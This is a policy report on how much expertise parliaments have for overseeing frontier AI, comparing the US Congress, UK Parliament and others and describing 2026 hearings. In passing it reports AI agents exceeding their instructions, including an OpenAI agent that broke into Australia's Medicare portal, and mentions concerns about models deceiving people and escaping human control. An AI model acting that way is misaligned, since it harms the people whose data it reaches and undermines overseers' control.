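Other American trials measured how much legislators draw on research. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration matches researchers with legislators' offices. Its pilot in Congress led to 79 requests for evidence from ten offices, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators* reports that the programme increased the use of research in bills on children and families in a later randomised trial. Scott et al. (2023) emailed research to state legislators, who then used more research language in social media posts about COVID-19. The increases in bills and posts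 could mean that legislators made better decisions, or only that they found better quotations for what they already believed.

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments run with a national association of municipalities. In one, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in exchange for the result of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about US$36. Those who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further when the study was large, but about a quarter did not change their estimates.

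The other experiment covered the mayors of 1,818 municipalities. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and 37.9% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, they asked local officials whether the municipality sent such letters. In the control group 32% did, and attending the session raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points. The average effect across everyone invited, including those who didn't attend, was about 4 points.

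Hjort and colleagues list other possible explanations. The session may have worked because mayors heard that the letters existed, or because it reminded them about tax, and a recommendation without any evidence might have worked just as well. The letters were also cheap and simple, while an incident-reporting duty for AI developers is neither, and no set of trials shows that such a duty works.

### What carries over to a national parliament

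A briefing that changes a backbencher's mind may still change no law, because a backbencher in a national parliament has to persuade a party, a committee and usually a minister, while a Brazilian mayor can order a letter to taxpayers. Members of many parliaments also have less freedom than American state legislators to support a bill against their party's wishes. But they can usually ask ministers questions without anyone's permission, so a parliament looking for early effects of expert advice should look at members' questions first and their votes later.

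The advantage of nonpartisan staff may carry over to some parliaments and not others. For *Evidence on Stage?*, Geddes interviewed members and staff in the British House of Commons and the German Bundestag. The British members trusted parliamentary officials as impartial, while many of the Germans questioned whether anybody can be neutral. An in-house AI analyst might therefore persuade fewer members in the Bundestag than the American results suggest.

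A parliament could run its own trial at little cost. Its research service could brief a randomly chosen half of the members on AI agents in March and the other half in May, then compare how many in each half asked a minister a technical question in April. However, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 14% in the share of members asking such questions, the service would need about 1,000 members in each group, and few parliaments have that many in total. Several parliaments could pool their results, or the service could brief each member on a few topics out of many, as the veterans' caucus did with bills.

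The service could also test understanding, on which a good briefing should have a larger effect. It might give members or their staff a two-page summary of a model's safety test that doesn't say who judged the answers, and count how many notice the omission.

*How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (Pereira and Zelizer, 2026) describes a newer trial that is more relevant to European parliaments. In 2024 the researchers began offering randomly chosen politicians in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom a course on using evidence, developed with the European Commission's research centre. The study covers 3,500 elected officials. The researchers registered it in July 2026, about 18 months after the course ended, so the registration protects less than usual against choosing outcomes after seeing the data.

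### Interviews, surveys and comparisons

Most research on scientific advice in legislatures is observational. It covers more countries than the experiments do and better shows how a parliament's rules shape the use of advice.

Geddes found that the Commons and the Bundestag use hearings for different purposes. In the Commons, officials suggest witnesses and write one briefing for all members of a committee, who can follow a subject from one answer to the next. In the Bundestag, parties nominate the witnesses, and members mostly question those their own party nominated, often with three to five minutes for the question and answer together. Using Boswell's terms, Geddes concludes that British committees use hearings more to solve problems and German ones more to support positions they already hold. The peer-reviewed version, Geddes (2024), in *Comparing evidence use in parliaments*, relies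 on qualitative material from the two parliaments, so it explains the practices well but doesn't measure how often hearings changed laws.

Members who choose TAB's studies by consensus may therefore still use hearings to score political points. A parliament that copies TAB without looking at its own hearing rules could end up with shared reports that members use for partisan ends.

*Social studies, technology assessment and the pandemic* (Moawad and Ludwicki-Ziegler, 2025) compares TAB with the French office OPECST and Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. It finds that TAB uses social research well but concentrates on a few long projects, which limits how many debates it can contribute to. OPECST uses very little social research. Social research matters for AI because, for example, whether a hospital notices a model's mistakes depends partly on how its staff work.

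Surveys show how people choose sources, or how they think they do. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented options whose features vary at random. The size of a programme's effect and its political and practical feasibility influenced policymakers' recommendations most, ahead of signs of a study's quality such as the evaluation method. A vivid but poorly supported claim about AI could therefore persuade policymakers more than a careful one, unless the briefing explains which evidence is weak.

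Lack of time also limits legislators' use of expert advice. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* reports that state legislators valued nonpartisan research but underused it, and suggests limiting the number of bills and setting a minimum time to read them.

The largest international survey, reported in *Global perspectives on scientists' roles in legislative policymaking* (Akerlof, Allegra and colleagues, 2022), questioned 183 specialists in science advice in 2018, half of them from developing countries. About 79% thought scientists should work closely with policymakers to integrate results into decisions, and 19% thought they should advocate particular policies. Respondents from developing countries were more open to advocacy. Only about one in ten respondents described their role solely as using scientific information in government, so the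 survey shows more about how people who provide advice would like the relationship to work than about legislators.

The main weakness of this research is that much of the evidence of influence is self-reported. Members like to appear well informed, advisers like to appear useful, and either may forget where an idea came from. Long, Green and colleagues (2020), in *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe a partial remedy for the US Congress, combining a survey of 80 staff with a systematic reading of bills for signs of research. Geddes and Moawad (2026), in *Knowledge Practices in Parliaments*, still thought that researchers knew comparatively little about the role parliaments play in how knowledge is used.

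Public records can also mislead about whether evidence persuaded legislators. *The use and misuse of health research by parliamentary politicians* traces research on second-hand smoke through the making of a New Zealand law. Of the 14 members who had heard evidence in the health committee and were still in parliament in 2003, 11 voted for the bill. The other three all belonged to opposition parties, so party membership may explain the votes just as well as persuasion does.

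### How to trace a recommendation

An analyst can trace a recommendation in a few days if the office wrote it clearly. The analyst first writes down who would have to act, what they would do and by when. This is possible for "require developers to notify the regulator within 72 hours" but not for "improve AI governance".

Next, they search for the same idea before the report was published, in party manifestos, ministers' speeches, submissions from companies and campaign groups, and foreign laws. This step is easy to skip, but it often shows that most of the report's apparent influence came from elsewhere. They then follow the idea through debates, amendments, questions, the government's reply and the final law, and note every change in wording. Finally, they ask the people who drafted the law where the text came from, including someone who opposed the law and has no reason to flatter the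 office. The search is worth repeating after six months, two years and five years, because slow changes will not show up in the first one.

Three of the 18 recommendations in OPECST's November 2024 report on AI show how this works in a country without a frontier developer.

The office wanted the Paris AI summit of February 2025 to abandon an approach "exclusively" focused on risks. The summit did take a broader approach, with sessions on work, culture and AI in the public interest. But the published recommendation came too late to set the agenda, because France had named the meeting the AI Action Summit and published its main themes before the office adopted its report. The rapporteurs may have influenced officials earlier, during their hearings.

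OPECST also recommended putting the global governance of AI under a single international organisation. This has not happened. About 60 countries, but not the United States or the United Kingdom, signed the summit's declaration, which created no such organisation. The UN, the OECD, the G7 and the network of AI safety institutes each continue their own work. This failure is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, because France could not have carried it out alone.

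The office's last recommendation was permanent monitoring of the government's AI policy. It partly carried this out with the follow-up hearing in April 2026, but one hearing in 16 months falls short of permanent monitoring. The National Assembly's law committee had also proposed the idea.

None of the three recommendations led to a law. They are too few to give a success rate for the whole report, and picking recommendations whose outcomes are easy to find favours the prominent ones. But the dates rule out the simplest claim about the summit, that France broadened the agenda because the report recommended it.

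Even if a recommendation came before a law and matched it word for word, that would not prove the recommendation influenced the law, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without it. Ministers and advisers read the same newspapers and talk to the same experts, and an incident can lead both to the same answer, as the Medicare breach may have done in Australia. Shared unusual wording is stronger evidence of influence than a shared idea, especially if a bill repeats a definition or a mistake found only in the office's report.

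A parliament should be careful about turning such traces into a target. Geddes cites analysis showing that British governments accept around 40% of select committees' recommendations. A committee could raise that figure by recommending what ministers already planned, or by asking them only to "consider" something. It would be more useful to record whether the government had already announced each recommended measure, and to look separately at the measures it had not announced.

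## How capacity compares with the US Congress and the UK Parliament

The US Congress and the UK Parliament have more technical staff than most legislatures. Both countries host frontier AI developers, but most of the bodies that advise their legislators are older than any of those developers, and Congress closed the best-known one in 1995.

### Congress after the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Committee chairs requested studies, which a board of 12 members of Congress, six from each party, had to approve. The requesting committee got the full report, and every member of Congress could have a summary. OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, or more than 30 a year. Germany's office published five full reports in 2023.

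The office closed for political reasons. Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising smaller government, and under Newt Gingrich, the new speaker of the House, they ended its funding the following year. Some of them thought the office duplicated work done elsewhere, wasted money and favoured the Democrats. The charge of bias is surprising, because Republicans held half the seats on the office's board. But only 12 of Congress's 535 members sat on that board, and the others may have known little about how it worked. Amo Houghton, a Republican who opposed the closure, warned that Congress was cutting off unbiased knowledge about science and technology.

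Closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) saved little money. Its budget in its last year was $21.9 million, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who has argued for bringing the office back, thinks a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. The total of $48.5 million is slightly more than OTA's last budget in today's money, although much of what Google and Meta spent had nothing to do with AI.

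Congress kept two other sources of advice. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, does much the same work as Canada's Library of Parliament. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, ran a small technology assessment programme from 2002. In 2019 it turned this into a full team for science, technology assessment and analytics, which has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but did not fully replace OTA.

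GAO has a legal right to see most federal agencies' records, an advantage that OTA's admirers tend to overlook. It could use this right to examine the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The centre made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 to test their models before release. Congress votes on the department's budget and can call its officials to hearings, but members normally learn about the centre's tests from the executive, as legislators do in other countries. Audit offices in many countries have rights similar to GAO's. If such an office hired two or three people who understood AI testing, it could tell its parliament how good the national institute's work was.

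### Fellows and who pays for them

Members of Congress also rely on technical experts paid by outside organizations. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains mid-career staff in its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. It also co-sponsors a network that takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

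Critics say such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, helped pay for Horizon's fellows, and some critics thought this gave one view of AI's dangers an unfair advantage in Congress. Kosar thinks the fellowships are broadly good, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government, but asks why Congress doesn't hire such people itself. Congress has the constitutional power to set the size and budget of its support agencies. He thinks few politicians will argue for more staff because voters often believe Congress already has too many.

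The fellowships have not closed the gap. Samuel Hammond, the Foundation for American Innovation's chief economist, describes congressional staff who come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Hammond's organisation offers help with this problem, so it has a reason to stress it. Still, most of the strongest models come from the US, so his account suggests that expertise does not simply spread from companies to the nearest legislature.

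Congress also needs more expertise than most parliaments because it writes its own laws, whereas in a parliamentary system civil servants who work for ministers develop most policy and draft most bills. In June 2026, for example, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft framework of almost 270 pages for governing frontier models. A parliament that mainly amends and questions the government's proposals can manage with fewer specialists, provided they are good at finding what a ministry has left out.

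### Advisers at Westminster

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began as a small charity funded by donations. In the 1980s a group of MPs and peers visited similar offices in the US, Germany and France and asked Margaret Thatcher's government to fund one in the UK. The government wanted proof that Parliament needed it, so the group raised the money itself and launched POST in 1989. Parliament took over the funding in stages from 1992 and made the office permanent in 2000. By then, relying on donations had slightly weakened its reputation for independence. This is still a practical route for a parliament whose leaders won't pay for an untested office, as long as it agrees in advance on a date for taking over the costs.

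POST has eight science advisers, who cover subjects from biology to energy. One of its four subject areas combines digital technology with the physical sciences, so only some of the eight work on AI. Their briefings are peer reviewed, and the office chooses its own topics after consulting parliamentarians. Academics and PhD students join POST for three months or more through schemes with research councils and scientific societies. These arrangements probably make its fellows less controversial than those in Congress.

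The House of Commons Library works faster. It published the briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) on 12 October 2026, the day before MPs questioned the developers. The briefing explains the main risks and the disagreement over whether superintelligence is possible. It also records that Labour promised in 2024 to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and that the government had not introduced a law to do so. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers a new power to make regulations on AI safety, mainly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it. An MP could have used these facts to ask officials at the hearing why the power was still unused.

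Select committees have their own clerks and subject specialists. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) lists powers that include requiring documents, examining witnesses and appointing specialist advisers.

Parliament's most valuable witness on frontier models is the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with recruiting technical specialists into government for less than companies pay. The government helped it recruit by exempting it from the usual civil service pay limits. But the institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its access to the newest models has come under threat.

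MPs have asked for more from the institute for years. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that in 2024 the Commons science committee wanted the institute to name the models it had tested before release, summarise the results and say whether it had asked for changes. Computer Weekly reported at the time that the committee was also worried about the institute's early trouble getting access to models.

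### London, September to November 2026

Several AI agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer, and three parliamentary exchanges followed within four days of each other in September. On 4 September the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the hacking of Hugging Face. On 7 September Narayan gave the House a written statement on the incidents and acknowledged that one of them had happened at the AI Security Institute. He also passed on the institute's finding about how fast models were improving at cyber tasks. The institute had published that finding in May, so an MP who relied on ministers for test results would have received it about four months later.

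The same day, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. The committee had asked in July to meet the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the date then offered fell in a recess, when members would be away. He added: "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament." The committee had this trouble even though the institute is a short walk away, so distance from a testing body is probably a smaller obstacle for other parliaments than the lack of any duty to answer them.

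Byrne had slightly more success with the minister, whom he wrote to on 16 September to ask about the government's approach to AI regulation. A week later Narayan (2026) replied that he had not written to his cabinet colleagues on the subject but had published an article in *The Times*, and enclosed a copy. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

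The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then invited the companies to a hearing. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), published on 22 September, announced that the hearing would take place three weeks later and gave examples of the questions. The committee planned to ask whether the law should require safety tests before release, and how anyone could stop competition from lowering safety standards. It also planned to ask whether the companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including deception by a model and signs that human control was failing. These are good questions to publish in advance, because a company cannot then say at the hearing that it needs time to check its policy.

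The hearing on 13 October took three hours. The agenda in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) set aside an hour for each panel.

| Time | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2 pm | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project; Aengus Lynch, AI researcher; Steven Adler, Guidelight AI Standards; Geoffrey Irving, Resolution |
| 3 pm | Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic; Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI; Owen Larter, Google DeepMind; Rob Sherman, Meta |
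| 4 pm | Henry de Zoete, AI Security Institute; Cat Little, Cabinet Office; Alexandra Jones, Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, told MPs that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high". He said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler, also formerly of OpenAI, described resistance inside the company to calling its technology dangerous. He left in late 2024 and accepted that the culture might have changed since (Koopman 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Former staff can describe how a company makes decisions, which an outside academic cannot, but their knowledge of its models quickly becomes outdated.

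MPs put this evidence to the companies straight away. They had an hour for four companies, or about 15 minutes each, questions included. Three of the four company witnesses worked in policy, and the agenda described the fourth, Larter, only as a senior director. A week earlier, Australia's parliament had heard from a more senior OpenAI executive and from someone at Anthropic with direct responsibility for safety, although the Medicare breach must have been part of the reason they appeared.

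Afterwards Byrne complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over what rules were necessary, and said senior officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. Byrne belongs to the governing party, so he had no obvious partisan reason to make the government look indecisive. According to UK Parliament, the committee will keep its inquiry open as individual reports come out and will return to unanswered questions. This gives it some of the benefits of the permanent AI committee that Australia's members asked for.

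### Ten gaps and a prime minister's warning

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689) on 18 November, 36 days after the hearing. The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, five of them about information. The government has no legal power to obtain access to models, nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims, developers need not produce evidence of safety before a release or report incidents afterwards, and whistleblowers lack enough protection. The other five concern the state's ability to define acceptable risks, control how companies train and use models internally, stop a deployment, impose safeguards on irreversible releases, and make someone pay for harm.

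The missing power of access is the one most relevant to expertise. The science committee had already worried about this gap two and a half years earlier, so in 2026 British MPs needed a government willing to legislate rather than another expert to tell them about it. Being well advised does not make a parliament more likely to have such a government.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs. He read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also reported that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham had the letter published that afternoon. MPs heard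 about the letter a day after it was sent, whereas the cyber results were four months old when they heard them, but the government decided the timing in both cases.

Burnham proposed four principles: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI should be a force for good. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript. Burnham also wrote to the Liaison Committee about AI the same day (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

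Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed his committee's report, and the two do overlap on incident reporting and independent checks. But Burnham attributed his new position to the institute, conversations with other leaders and the companies, some of which had told him governments needed to intervene. He also suggested that the independent experts might work inside AI companies, as an Australian committee had proposed in October. The report may have influenced him, but 12 days is a short time, and several people were giving him similar advice.

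*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but Burnham's principles did not include a legal power to obtain models. It also announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. When Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, given that Anthropic had just redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, Burnham pointed to his private conversations with them, but MPs could not check what the companies had said.

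### Six legislatures side by side

The table compares the two host-country legislatures with four that have no frontier developer. "Not found" does not mean that no figure exists.

| | US Congress | UK Parliament | Germany | France | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology analysts per 100 members | About 19 | 1.2 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Yearly budget for technology assessment | Not found for GAO; OTA had $21.9 million | Not found | About €2.6 million | Not found | No dedicated office | No dedicated office |
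| Power over witnesses | Subpoena, with criminal penalties | Summons, with weak penalties | Compulsion by committees of inquiry | Compulsion by committees of inquiry | Summons, of little use abroad | Summons, of little use abroad |
| Developers' attendance | Heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 | Four companies, 2026 | Not found | Rapporteurs visited them in the US, 2024 | Not found | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 2026 |
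| Route to test results | Commerce Department | Institute as witness, ministers | Ministers, EU AI Office | Ministers, EU AI Office | Ministers, budget hearings | Ministers, estimates hearings |
| Time from request to report | Not found | 57 days | About six months at most | 16 months | Not found | Three months |

In the first row, GAO's team has at least 100 staff for the 535 voting members of Congress, or about 19 per 100 members. POST has eight science advisers for the 650 members of the House of Commons, or 1.2 per 100. POST also serves the House of Lords, and counting peers would cut its figure by more than half. Both figures cover all of science and technology, not just AI. The US figure is also generous because it counts everyone in the team, including people who analyse data for audits.

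Even with a generous allowance for these differences, Congress has several times as many technology staff per member as the UK Parliament. Both countries host a frontier developer, so hosting one cannot explain the gap, but money and the structure of government probably can. OTA's last budget, in today's dollars, was about $84,000 for each member of Congress, while Germany's office costs around €4,100 for each of the Bundestag's 630 members.

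The UK's figure of 57 days understates how long the work took. It runs from the published invitations on 22 September to the report on 18 November, but the report also draws on evidence about AI and the workforce that the committee heard in April. The Joint Committee on Human Rights needed nearly 14 months for its own AI report. It began the inquiry on 25 July 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2025), and published on 14 September 2026. The report covered discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, and found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. A parliament can get a short report on a few urgent questions within two months, but it shouldn't expect a full legal review in that time.

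Transformer credits Germany with one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, published six months after the launch of ChatGPT. If the launch prompted the request, the Bundestag's office spent at most about six months on the study, so Germany's entry is an upper limit. At the time, Congress had no comparable office, and the Bundestag had no frontier developer to consult.

### What a legislature gains from a developer at home

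Congress's clearest advantage is its jurisdiction over American companies. If a company refuses to answer questions, a committee can subpoena it and seek prosecution if it doesn't comply. Two former advisers to President Trump, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, each served four months in prison in 2024 for defying congressional subpoenas. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, though, so the threat is weaker when the president sides with the witness. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both testified to the Senate voluntarily in 2023, probably knowing that senators could subpoena them. Altman declined Australia's invitation in 2026.

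The UK has much less of this power. Its jurisdiction covers Google DeepMind's work in London, but three of the four companies at the October hearing do their main research elsewhere. All four came by invitation. The Commons could order a witness in Britain to attend, but it has not fined anyone since 1666.

Proximity to AI developers is harder to assess, because the same contacts that inform a legislature can compromise it. London has many people who have trained large models, and the institute can recruit some of them. But people also move from government to AI companies. Lord Booth-Smith, who spoke for Anthropic in October, sits in the House of Lords and was chief of staff to the former prime minister Rishi Sunak. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research.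 In the letter the House of Commons published, Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. According to Burges Salmon, a Lords committee had already urged the government to guard against regulatory capture, including at the AI Security Institute.

A prime minister's access to company heads may have little to do with whether the country hosts a frontier AI developer. Two days before he spoke to the Liaison Committee, Burnham talked to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and to Amodei, whose company is American. Britain has a respected testing institute and the next G20 presidency, which gave Amodei good reasons to take the call. The leader of a small country with neither might have waited longer to speak to him.

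The UK Parliament could have heard most of the former staff who appeared in October even if the country hosted no AI developer. Kokotajlo and Adler had worked for OpenAI, a San Francisco company, and any parliament could have invited them. Only Irving had an obvious British connection, since he had worked at DeepMind in London and then as the institute's chief scientist. A committee in Ottawa or Nairobi could hear the same people by video, though it could offer them less legal protection than Congress could.

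The rest of what British and American legislators have comes mainly from wealth and history. The Congressional Research Service dates from 1914, GAO from 1921 and POST from 1989, 21 years before DeepMind was founded. The AI Security Institute is a harder case, because Sunak set it up after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and a government in a country without DeepMind might have been slower to see the need. But Japan and Singapore, which have no frontier developer, had institutes within about six months. Money then made a large difference, as the latest British budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI and defending public services against AI-enabled attacks, many times what Canada has promised its institute.

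If Google moved DeepMind to California, Parliament would lose its power over one developer, and the institute would lose some of its local supply of recruits. POST, the Commons Library and the committees would continue as before, and the institute would keep its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The business committee could hold almost the same hearing with the same witnesses. This suggests that a domestic developer gives a legislature leverage and useful contacts, but only a small part of its expertise. That conclusion is a judgment, since there are only two host countries to compare. Hosting may also have made British and American voters, journalists and members more interested in AI, which would encourage spending on advice.

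A parliament of 200 members would need two or three science advisers to match POST's ratio of advisers to members. It probably couldn't afford an adviser for each field, so it would have to decide whether one of them should work only on AI.

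## What limited parliamentary expertise means for global oversight of AI

A parliament can vote on what a foreign developer may sell, build or supply in its country, what the developer must report, and whether the country joins a treaty on AI. It cannot send inspectors to a developer's offices abroad, however good its science advisers are. These votes give countries without a frontier developer some influence over global oversight, meaning all the checks that governments and international bodies place on the strongest models. How well they use this influence depends partly on whether members of parliament understand what they are voting on.

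### Powers over developers abroad

Conditions on market access are the broadest of these powers. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, covers foreign companies but applies its safety duties only above a technical threshold. Members voting on such a threshold need to know which existing models it would cover and how soon that is likely to change.

Few countries have gone even that far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, guidance and strategies in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that it counts as having no frontier developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were binding. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The paper rates Kenya's draft duties on AI providers among the most demanding in the sample, although the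 bill has no rules for foundation models. The data end on 30 July 2026, before Australia's government promised to make frontier companies allow independent evaluation.

Even a country with a small market can bargain with a developer that wants to build a data centre there, because the developer needs land, electricity and permits. In October 2026 Australia's AI committee proposed that companies training models in the country give security agencies early access to new ones. Before members vote on a condition like this, they should find out whether a planned centre will train models or only run finished ones, how long a useful test takes, and whether the agencies have anyone to carry it out.

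Public purchasing is probably the easiest power for a small country to use, because a ministry can write conditions into a contract without a new law. In March 2025, Australia's public accounts committee recommended a framework for AI use across the whole government. Such a framework could require suppliers to report incidents and give notice before withdrawing or changing a model. Members would need to know how quickly a ministry could switch to another model, and whether the supplier can change the model without changing its name. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends focusing on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than price.

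Duties to report incidents are harder to draft than they look. Schwab and colleagues found that most existing duties come from older rules and fall on the businesses that use AI. A bank might therefore have to report a failure while the developer that caused it has no duty to report anything. Schwab and colleagues also cite a comparison of California and EU rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had first tried and failed to get data from a national health institute. Members considering the reporting duty that Australia's prime minister promised in November could ask whether it would cover the failed attempt.

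Finally, parliaments have some power over treaties. The German and Dutch parliaments must approve important treaties before ratification. In Canada, the government ratifies treaties, and Parliament votes only on any laws needed to carry them out. In either system, members have to judge whether anyone could detect a violation.

### From weak expertise to weak oversight

The argument that these parliaments' lack of expertise weakens global oversight has four premises:

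1. The risks of frontier models cross borders.
2. Host countries may put their own companies first.
3. Other countries can check developers and host countries only if they have independent knowledge.
4. Most of their parliaments lack that knowledge.

There is good evidence, including the Medicare breach, that the risks cross borders. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls, but people can make the images wherever the model is available. Some harms stay local. For example, a national regulator can deal with an employer's biased hiring software without help from abroad.

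The evidence about host countries is mixed. In September 2026 President Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026). American companies also seek their government's help against foreign rules. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good* cites 260 complaints that ten US technology lobby groups made to American trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. Most of these rules were not about AI safety, and the largest category was limits on moving data across borders. The complaints also do not show that Washington acted on them.

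On the other hand, the US government was willing to restrict Anthropic's strongest models in June, and the Dutch cabinet heard nothing beforehand. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain's government has also declined to back a bill banning superintelligence, which more than 70 members of both houses supported. Ministers may have had reasons other than helping companies, so it is safer to say that host countries follow their own interests, which sometimes differ from those of other countries.

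Countries without frontier AI developers need findings that neither the developer nor its government controls, but they don't each have to produce them. The International AI Safety Report and the EU AI Office already produce some. A parliament still needs someone who can tell whether a finding produced elsewhere is current and answers the parliament's question.

Most parliaments probably lack such a person, since few have a technology assessment office, though nobody appears to have measured this across countries. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that only a few states take part continuously in the main international efforts, but this observation is about governments and is little evidence of what members of parliament know.

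Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on the further assumption that a better-informed parliament would change what its government does. This is the weakest part of the argument. British MPs knew for more than two years that their institute had trouble getting access to models, and the government still has no legal power to demand it. The low share of binding rules that Schwab and colleagues found could mean that legislators don't understand frontier models, or that they understand them well but don't want a dispute with Washington.

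The finding that three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI does suggest a lack of technical knowledge. The more precise definitions are mostly in guidance and strategies, which nobody can enforce. Expertise is therefore likely to matter most when a parliament already has a bill or treaty to consider, and less when the government does not intend to act.

### Reasons to worry less

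A few well-funded evaluators may serve everyone better than many weak ones. People who can test frontier models are scarce, and each additional group with access to an unreleased model makes a leak more likely. A developer facing 20 separate tests would also probably give each tester less time. This is a convincing argument against building 20 national laboratories, but if the few evaluators all work for host countries, everyone else depends on what those countries choose to share. In June 2026 G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. A country that gets access on those terms could lose it by criticising what it finds.

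Governments, not parliaments, negotiate international agreements. The leaders of nine countries, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the heads of nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in Paris on 9 November. The declaration is a diplomatic statement, so members of parliament had nothing to ratify and no chance to amend it.

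Parliaments may still have to pass laws to carry out their governments' commitments on AI. Governments promised to let whistleblowers raise concerns without legal or professional retaliation, and recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible when large-scale damage crosses borders. In most countries, ministers cannot change employment or liability law on their own.

The companies promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already complies. A member of parliament who notices this wording can ask the minister what any signatory company will do in 2027 that it did not do in 2026.

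Knowledgeable parliaments can also choose badly. A parliament with good advisers may use them to protect a domestic company, or to find better arguments for what the majority already wanted. Advice makes it more likely that someone will notice a meaningless duty in a bill before the vote, but members may pass it anyway.

Different rules in each country also create costs, as Google pointed out at the Australian inquiry. Schwab and colleagues summarise a disagreement about these costs. One side thinks developers can comply cheaply because they sell the same model everywhere and only have to change the paperwork, so a strict law in one country does little for people in another. The other side points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself. It argues that customising a model for each market would be expensive, so the companies that signed the code would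 follow it worldwide.

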